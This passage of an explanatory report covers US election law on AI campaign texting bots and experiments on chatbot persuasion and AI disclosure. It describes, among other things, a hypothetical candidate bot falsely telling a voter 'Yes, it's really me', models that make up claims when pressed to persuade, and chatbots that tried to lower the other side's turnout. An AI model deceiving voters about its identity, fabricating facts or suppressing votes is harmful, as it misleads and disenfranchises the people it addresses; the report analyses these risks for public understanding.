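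That answer is less convincing for a candidate's bot than for most other bots. The committee conceded that some bots might follow a person's message so closely that regulating them would affect that person's free speech. A candidate's bot is designed to follow the message that closely, and its messages are political speech, which US courts protect most strongly. The committee's better argument was that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements because they burden speakers less than other restrictions do. A campaign that has to add "I'm an AI assistant" can still say everything else it wants.

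### New Jersey's pending bill

New Jersey's bill fits texting bots much better than either of the laws Javaid mentioned. The law firm O'Toole Scrivo's *Proposed New Jersey Legislation Signals Expanding AI Compliance Obligations* (2026) explained that Assembly Bill 4729 defines a chatbot as software that simulates human conversation through "textual or aural communications". The bill covers information about voting, such as registration and polling hours, and about a candidate's accomplishments, policy positions or qualifications, which is most of what a campaign's bot is meant to provide.

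The chatbot would have to disclose clearly, before delivering any content, that generative AI is providing it. A violation would not require proof of intent to deceive. The first violation would cost $6,000 and each later one $12,000. It is unclear from the summary whether a campaign that texts 10,000 people without a disclosure has committed one violation or 10,000, so the penalty could be a minor expense or enough to bankrupt the campaign.

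The rule covers the chatbot's content, and a person may have written the starter text, so a campaign could comply by putting the disclosure at the start of the bot's first reply. Sam would already have mentioned his mother's dialysis before that disclosure appeared.

The bill would take effect 30 days after enactment, but there is no sign that it passed before the midterms. The last step recorded in LegiList's *A 4729* (2026), a legislative tracking page, is the bill's referral to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 11 May. Javaid accurately wrote that New Jersey campaigns "may soon" have to disclose.

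### Why deepfake laws miss text conversations

Many states have passed laws against election deepfakes, but most of those laws address fabricated images, video and audio. Legislators were mainly worried about convincing recordings of things a candidate never did or said. A bot that sends only text can claim to be the candidate without creating what these laws define as deceptive media.

California's deepfake law, as published by FindLaw, prohibits distributing "materially deceptive audio or visual media" of a candidate, with actual malice, within 60 days of an election. Someone can avoid the ban by adding the statement "This ____ has been manipulated" and filling in the blank with "image", "video" or "audio", none of which describes a text message.

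The laws also tend to treat the candidate in the fake as its victim. California's law does cover media intended to deceive people into voting *for* a candidate, so the candidate's consent would not automatically excuse it. But that provision would apply only if a campaign used a fake recording or picture.

Older election laws can still apply to what a bot tells voters. The California Attorney General's *Consumer Alert* says that intentionally misleading people about their eligibility to vote, or about where and when to vote, is a crime in the state. A group that deliberately loaded false polling hours into a bot could face prosecution whether or not it disclosed that it was using AI. An honest mistake in the bot's documents would not count as intentional.

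### The Federal Communications Commission

Federal rules on AI in campaign communications are stricter for phone calls than for texts. In January 2024, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" voices under the 1991 law on automatic dialling and robocalls. Callers therefore generally need the recipient's consent, must identify who is responsible for the call, and must offer a way to opt out of certain calls, according to Wiley's *FCC Sets October Comment Deadlines on NPRM for AI Generated Calls* (2024).

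The ruling covers AI phone callers such as Ashley but not bots that only write. It also does not require callers to disclose that a voice is AI-generated. Later in 2024, the FCC proposed requiring callers to tell people when they were receiving an AI-generated call, and it accepted public comments until 10 October (Federal Register, 2024).

The proposal was much weaker for texts. According to Wiley's *FCC Proposes New Rules for AI Generated Calls and Texts* (2024), senders of autodialled texts with AI-generated content would have had to mention the AI when asking people for consent to receive them. There is no sign that the FCC adopted the plan. Even if it had, a campaign whose staff send each starter text by hand might not have had to tell voters about the AI, because it doesn't use an autodialler under the FCC's 2020 ruling.

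Court decisions have since made the 2020 ruling less important. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the term "autodialler" to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns choose numbers from a voter file, so many can argue that their systems fall outside the definition even if software sends every text. In 2025 the Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law, so neither side can rely on an FCC ruling as much as before.

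By the autumn of 2026 the FCC was considering whether to loosen its rules on political calls. Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, had asked the agency to let campaigns call mobile phones without prior consent. The request included calls with AI-generated voices, according to ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, urged the FCC to refuse. Two weeks before the election, a spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order, according to EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026).

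The FCC could also weaken state disclosure laws. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) described an executive order telling the FCC to consider a federal AI disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. California's attorney general and 23 others had already opposed an FCC inquiry into overriding state AI laws, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). A federal standard could help voters if it required every texting bot to identify itself, but it could also replace stricter state rules.

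### The Federal Election Commission

Federal election law prohibits two kinds of fraudulent misrepresentation. A candidate for federal office, or that candidate's staff or agent, may not fraudulently claim to act for *another* candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Nobody may fraudulently claim to act for a candidate or party in order to raise money. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) declined to write separate rules for AI and stated that the existing ban applies whatever technology someone uses.

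A bot that answers for its own candidate probably violates neither part of the law, which weakens the legal case for calling it an impersonator. When Calder's bot asks Sam for $25, it is raising money for her campaign with her permission. Sam may wrongly believe that Calder typed the request, but the law concerns false claims about whom a person represents. Its wording doesn't require a campaign to reveal whether a human or a machine wrote the message.

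The result could be different for a super PAC. If it ran a bot as "Ruth Calder" without her approval and asked voters for money, it could violate the fundraising ban. If Calder's campaign supplied or approved the persona, regulators might treat the texting as coordinated spending, a form of contribution that super PACs may not make to candidates. A super PAC could avoid both problems by presenting the bot as its own assistant, so it is rather puzzling that Subtext markets a candidate persona to such groups.

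The FEC could not have settled any of these questions at any point during the midterm campaign. It needs four commissioners to issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement, and it had had fewer since the spring of 2025. Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, reported that only two remained and that the backlog exceeded 300 enforcement matters. The Senate was expected to vote on two Republican nominees on the evening of 7 December, five weeks after the election. Their confirmation would give the commission the four members it needs.

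Campaigns still had to obey the law while the FEC lacked a quorum. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC can enforce the law once a quorum returns and that the Justice Department can bring criminal cases without one. But the delay helped violators, because about a third of pending cases were nearing the five-year limit for civil penalties. Cautious campaigns were also worse off, because they could not get a binding answer from the commission before using a bot.

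### AI developers and phone carriers

AI developers can forbid uses of their models that the law allows. For the 2024 elections, OpenAI barred people from building chatbots that pretended to be candidates, and it suspended two candidates' bots. Its usage policy of October 2025 still prohibited political campaigning. A campaign bot built on OpenAI's models would have broken that policy even if it told voters in every message that it was an AI.

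Anthropic, which makes Claude, also announced in 2024 that candidates could not use its model to build chatbots that pretended to be them. In 2025 it relaxed its broad ban on campaign content but continued to prohibit deceptive uses and voter targeting. Under those terms, a public chatbot that explained a candidate's platform would more likely have been allowed than a bot that sorted voters for later messages. Either company may have changed its rules before the November 2026 election.

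A vendor can easily avoid such rules by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numerical weights, and running it on its own computers. The developer may attach conditions to the licence. Meta's terms for its Llama 3 models, for example, prohibited users from representing the output as human-written, but Meta could not switch off a copy running on somebody else's server.

Phone carriers have more practical control, because nearly every text crosses their networks. Before sending bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers, a campaign generally has to register itself and the purpose of its messages with the Campaign Registry, a company that keeps these records for the industry. Political senders usually also need approval from Campaign Verify, a nonprofit that checks whether a committee is what it claims to be. Carriers can block senders who skip these steps or ignore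 opt-outs.

The checks are meant to establish who is sending the texts and whether people can stop them, but they do little to establish who or what writes the replies. They also don't fully resolve Stefanie Party's complaint that she could not tell who was texting her, because the carrier may have a verified name on file while she sees only a phone number. Carriers already ask for sample messages at registration, so they could require campaigns that use bots to include an AI disclosure in the sample. That requirement would cover campaigns in every state without new legislation, though carriers would need some way to check that the real texts matched the sample.

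### One bot in three states

Suppose Ruth Calder is running for president and the same bot texts voters in California, North Dakota and Wisconsin. A staff member sends the first message, "Hi Sam, it's Ruth. What matters most to you this year?" The bot then replies in the first person as Ruth and never mentions AI.

Since 2024, Wisconsin, where Defend Our Courts used its virtual assistant, has required a notice on political audio and video made substantially with generative AI, with a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation. The law does not cover written messages, so Defend Our Courts went further than the law required when it described its bot as a "virtual assistant".

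The table applies each state's main rules to three things Calder's bot might do.

| What the bot does | California | North Dakota | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately explains her policies as "I" | Probably lawful, because the content is accurate and texts may not count as "online" | No AI disclaimer needed for text | No AI notice needed for text |
| Writes "Yes, it's really me" when Sam asks | Strong evidence of deception, but only if the bot law covers texts | No AI disclaimer needed, though the ban on false political advertising might apply | No AI notice needed for text |
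| Sends a recording in an AI copy of her voice | The deepfake law could apply if the campaign meant to deceive voters | Disclaimer required, in the exact words of the law | AI notice required |

Sam would probably feel most deceived by the second message, because he asked a direct question and got a false answer. But the states' AI laws deal more clearly with the recording, even if Calder approved every word of it. Legislators wrote those laws with a particular technology in mind, so the difference has little to do with how badly each message misleads him.

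Calder's campaign could avoid most of this uncertainty by changing the starter text to "Hi Sam, it's the Calder campaign. Our AI assistant will answer your questions." This disclosure should protect the campaign under California's bot law and would probably satisfy New Jersey's bill if it passed. North Dakota would still require its own disclaimer on the recording. For ordinary text conversations, the campaign could use the same disclosure in every state. The cost of complying with different state laws is therefore a poor excuse for leaving it out.

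## What experiments show about persuasion and disclosure

Disclosure laws and company policies are based on the assumptions that a bot can change voters' minds and that voters respond differently once they know they are texting with an AI. Researchers have tested both assumptions on tens of thousands of people and found much stronger evidence for the first. None of these experiments used a candidate's own texting bot, so applying the results to the 2026 midterms requires some calculation and a fair amount of guesswork.

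### AI against debaters and canvassers

The toughest test so far compared AI with people of proven persuasive skill. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the three studies of opinion, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers measured each persuader's effect by comparing participants' final ratings with the control group's, adjusting for initial ratings.

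The human experts had considerable help. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The canvassers, from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

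| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, but when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, its effect had fallen to 1.9 points. The researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

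A fourth study is relevant to fundraising, one of the main tasks campaigns use bots for. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The researchers supplied the money, and people may be more careful with their own. About four and a half months later, neither conversation detectably affected a new donation.

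### What happens at the length of a text

The AI's replies in these studies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The AI would mostly lose this advantage by text, because a standard message holds 160 characters and one of its replies would fill about a dozen.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI held to roughly the pace of the coached human debaters, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply. Its lead in persuasion over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, which suggests that the AI's original lead came mainly from supplying more information.

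This is only partly reassuring about texting bots. The slowed AI still moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as coached champions did and about twice as much as ordinary people. Campaign volunteers are more like the ordinary people. If the result carries over to texting, a bot limited to short texts could still be far more persuasive than the volunteer it replaces.

The experiment also changed reply length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more. Convos advertises replies within 30 seconds, three times faster than the slowed AI. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, the word limit probably matters more than speed, and a bot could partly get around it by keeping the voter texting longer.

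### What the conversation adds

An ordinary mass text can also make an argument, so the case for using a bot depends on what conversation adds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 people in the UK, who talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by AI. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another.

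*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one. The two results may be compatible, because conversation added only about three points in the UK study and a smaller experiment could miss a gain of that size. The UK study deserves more weight because it was larger, but it compared a full conversation with a message longer than most campaign texts, so it doesn't establish how much two or three short replies would add.

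Personalisation made little difference in either study, though Tom Carroll of Convos has said campaigns need to deliver it at scale. In the UK study, giving the AI information about the participant added 0.43 points on average, and no personalisation method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues found that messages tailored to the individual did not clearly beat a generic one. Campaigns may still gain from using voter data to decide whom to text.

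The UK study also offers little support for building rapport as a way to change opinions. Telling the AI to use "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Andrew Missey of Convos recommends rapport mainly as preparation for a request, such as asking for a donation, a use the UK study did not test.

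### More facts, more of them wrong

Of the eight strategies in the 2025 UK study, telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the AI was simply told to be persuasive. But it made the AI less accurate. For one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that 30% of claims would be wrong with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, compared with an average of 16% across all the conversations.

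False claims did not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand of Cornell University, one of the study's senior authors, told 404 Media in *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that a model pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts "making up stuff".

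A campaign's bot could run out of facts sooner, because the documents it works from may contain only a few paragraphs on an issue such as hospitals. If its software limits it to those paragraphs, it loses some of the information that made AI so persuasive in the experiments. If the campaign tells it to argue hard anyway, it is more likely to make things up. However, short texts leave less room for claims of any kind.

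Voters are unlikely to catch the errors. In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accuracy varied greatly between models, and some newer models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. A campaign can therefore reduce errors by choosing a more accurate model, but voters cannot tell which model it chose.

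### What a shift of 3.9 points means

Most of these experiments were about policies rather than candidates. The best-known experiment on candidates was published in *Nature* in December 2025. In late August and early September 2024, researchers had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

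Those figures are points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, so a 3.9-point shift does not mean that 3.9% of Trump voters switched sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale still strongly prefers Trump. Rand told Scientific American that a shift of a couple of points was "not a huge effect".

In News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in 25 American participants reported a change in voting intention. That is 4%, almost the same as the 3.9-point shift, so it may be the same result expressed as a share of participants. Even if it is a separate measure, people do not always vote the way they tell researchers they will. In the US, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

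The researchers repeated the experiment before national elections in Canada, with 1,530 people, and Poland, with 2,118. In both countries, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Rand told 404 Media that Harris and Trump were already very well known and that people who have heard more arguments respond less to new ones.

If he is right, the American result may understate how much a bot could sway voters in a midterm race, because few voters knew as much about Ace Parsi or Chris Taylor as they did about Trump. But many people vote for a party whatever they know about its candidate, and that habit may be hard for a bot to change in a House race. Voters in the Wisconsin court election seem easier for a bot to persuade, because the race was officially nonpartisan and many of them were undecided two months before the vote.

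Facts also mattered in this experiment, where the chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Waldron reports that in all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Rand suggested that the models had learned this from internet text.

### Compared with campaign advertising

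Waldron described the pro-Harris chatbot's effect as roughly four times that of ads tested in 2016 and 2020. Those ads were tested in other experiments with other participants, so the comparison is loose. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots and ads directly in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants, some of whom watched a real ad of 30 to 60 seconds while others talked to a chatbot.

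Chatbots raised support for letting undocumented immigrants qualify for lower in-state college fees by 20.3 percentage points, and the ad raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but that comparison is weaker because a technical fault showed a blank page to people who were meant to see the ad, so the researchers estimated its effect from an earlier experiment. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least. Telling the models to use facts did not make them more persuasive overall, and it made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, which suggests that the best strategy depends on the model.

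A year earlier, the same group had found AI about as persuasive as campaign ads (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*). The 2026 experiments used newer models, but the chatbots also wrote much more. The chatbot typically wrote 258 words over five turns (about 50 a message) in the first 2025 experiment, and 614 words over seven turns (nearly 90 a message) in the first 2026 experiment.

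The earlier chatbots therefore wrote messages about the length of a long text, and they were as persuasive as an ad. The earlier results may be a better guide to a texting bot than the larger effects from 2026, although newer models might be more persuasive in 50 words.

### Whether disclosure weakens the effect

Most of the persuasion described so far happened with disclosure. The chatbots in the *Nature* experiment and the 2025 UK study changed participants' opinions even though, Waldron reports, the researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI. Participants in the *Nature* experiment also knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which is more than a voter learns from the words "virtual assistant."

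In the 2026 contest with debaters and canvassers, by contrast, participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI, so the results, including the donations, show what a bot can do without disclosure. Limiting the AI to short, slow replies made it seem more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. Text messages are similarly short, which is another reason to doubt that voters will recognise a bot on their own.

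Chen and colleagues tested the effect of disclosure in 2025 with a chatbot that argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The chatbot introduced itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI, but was otherwise the same. The two versions were equally persuasive. The difference between them was 0.00 on a five-point scale, compared with a total effect of 0.36, and it was still close to zero five weeks later.

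Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found much the same with written messages. They showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. AI wrote all the messages, but some participants read that the author was an expert AI model, some read that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Those labelled as AI raised it by 0.11 points more than those with no label, a difference well within chance.

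Neither experiment can rule out a small effect. Given their margins of error, disclosure could reduce a bot's immediate persuasive power by up to about a fifth. Older participants also responded about three points less well to the AI label than to the human one. Still, a campaign would probably preserve very little persuasive power by leaving out the disclosure.

The results also suggest that disclosure may do little to protect voters from persuasion, since voters who know that an AI is writing seem to find its arguments about as convincing as voters who don't. Disclosure may still be worth requiring because people want to know whom they are talking to and can then decide what to reveal. Without a label, 39% of Gallegos and colleagues' participants thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

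Some other studies seem to contradict these findings. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a review of the research, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human-written. In another, people rated the source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice. These studies mostly measured opinions of the message or its author. People's ratings of how persuasive a message is are a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, so a voter who dislikes hearing from a bot can still be persuaded by it.

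### Replying and trusting

Disclosure could also affect whether voters reply and what they think of the candidate, and much less is known about either.

The sellers' evidence on how disclosure affects replies is an anecdote from Missey, who told Campaigns & Elections that some people have longer conversations when they know they are texting with an AI. That could easily be true without disclosure increasing the total amount of conversation. Suppose 1,000 people reply to a text that does not mention AI and send four messages each. If disclosure puts off the 200 who dislike AI and the other 800 send five messages each, the average conversation is longer, but the total is still 4,000 messages and the campaign has lost a fifth of the people who would have replied. To rule this out, Convos would need to report how many people replied with and without disclosure, ideally after choosing at random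 who received which text.

The closest independent evidence comes from Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, who found that people were as willing to talk to a campaign's chatbot as to a human campaigner. But saying in a survey that you would talk to a chatbot takes less effort than answering a real text.

On trust, however, Americans in the same survey judged the organisation using the chatbot more harshly. The experiments on opinion cannot show whether this would hurt a candidate. The messages in Gallegos and colleagues' study did not come from a campaign, and researchers ran the chatbots in the *Nature* experiment, so participants had no reason to blame Harris or Trump for using one. Ruth Calder, the invented candidate from the earlier examples, would be responsible for her own bot. Sam might accept its argument about the hospital and still think less of her for not answering him herself.

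Calder could also lose Sam's trust by hiding the bot, if Sam found out later. A fair test would therefore compare a bot that identifies itself at the start with one that some voters later discover is a bot, and none of these experiments did that.

### From paid participants to voters

Chen and colleagues describe persuasion as two steps, in which a voter first has to receive a message and then accept it. Most experiments measure only the second step. The 2026 contest, for example, paid participants about £12 an hour, excluded those who failed a check that they were engaging properly, and held conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. Voters who get a campaign's text may be busy and can ignore it. Rand has also pointed out that chatbots persuade only if people engage with them, which Waldron calls "a high bar to clear".

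Participants in the 2025 UK study could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, but they continued for seven turns and nine minutes on average. Payment therefore does not fully explain why they kept going, and some people evidently find arguing about politics with an AI interesting. But these participants had already signed up to take surveys and were probably more patient than the average recipient of a campaign text.

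Voters who reply to a campaign's texts are self-selected. Some already support the candidate and can't be persuaded much further. Some want the texts to stop, and others are opponents who enjoy arguing. Participants in the experiments most resemble undecided voters with an open mind and fifteen minutes to spare, who may be fairly rare among those who reply.

### A million texts

Suppose Calder's campaign texts a million people and 10,000 of them talk with the bot, which is about the response rate in Wisconsin. The table shows estimates of how many would vote for her as a result. The estimates count each point of movement in the *Nature* experiment as one person in a hundred changing their vote, which probably overstates the bot's effect. The other percentages are guesses.

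| Step | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who converse | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Do not already support Calder | 40%, or 4,000 | 60%, or 6,000 | 80%, or 8,000 |
| Will vote | 50%, or 2,000 | 60%, or 3,600 | 80%, or 6,400 |
| Change their choice after the conversation | 1.5%, or 30 | 4%, or 144 | 10%, or 640 |
| Have not changed back by election day | A third, or 10 | A third, or 48 | All, or 640 |

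The cautious column uses the pro-Trump chatbot's effect, the middle column uses the pro-Harris chatbot's effect, and the generous column uses the effect in Canada and Poland. The conversation is assumed to take place about a month before the election in the first two columns and just before it in the third.

In the middle case, Calder gains 48 votes from a million texts. If all 48 people would otherwise have voted for her opponent, the margin changes by 96 votes, or about a hundredth of a percentage point in a race with a million votes cast. In the generous case, the margin changes by 1,280 votes, or 0.13 points, which would decide only an extremely close election.

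The true number could well be lower. The experiments measured conversations of about six or seven turns, and Javaid reported that only 10 to 20% of people who reply to a campaign go on to exchange ten or more texts with it. If only those longer exchanges persuade people as well as the experimental conversations did, the middle case falls to between 5 and 10 votes.

The estimate leaves out turnout, which may be a more realistic goal for a texting bot because it can tell supporters where to vote without having to persuade them. 404 Media reports that the chatbots in the *Nature* experiment also tried to make their own side more likely to vote and the other side less likely, so a campaign could use the same technology to discourage people from voting. If mistakes about polling places kept 1% of the 10,000 from voting, that would be 100 people, more than the bot wins over in the middle case.

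The other 990,000 people, who never reply, could matter even more. If the starter text annoyed one in 10,000 of them so much that they didn't vote for Calder when they otherwise would have, she would lose 99 votes, twice what she gained from the conversations. If it won over the same proportion instead, her gain would triple. Calder's campaign therefore has good reason to test how a disclosure affects people who read only the starter text.

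Using a simulation, Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with an AI chatbot and $100 with conventional campaign methods, but they noted that conventional methods were much easier to expand. In the middle case, 144 people change their minds at first. At $100 each, persuading them would be worth $14,400, or about 1.4 cents per text. If the texts and the bot cost more than that, Calder would do better to spend the money on conventional persuasion, unless the bot also brought in donations or volunteers.

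These estimates depend heavily on the response rate. At 10%, the top of the range that Javaid reported, 100,000 people would talk to the bot and the middle case would rise to 480 votes. If the response rate stayed at 1%, a bot that persuaded twice as many of the people it talked to would gain only 96 votes.
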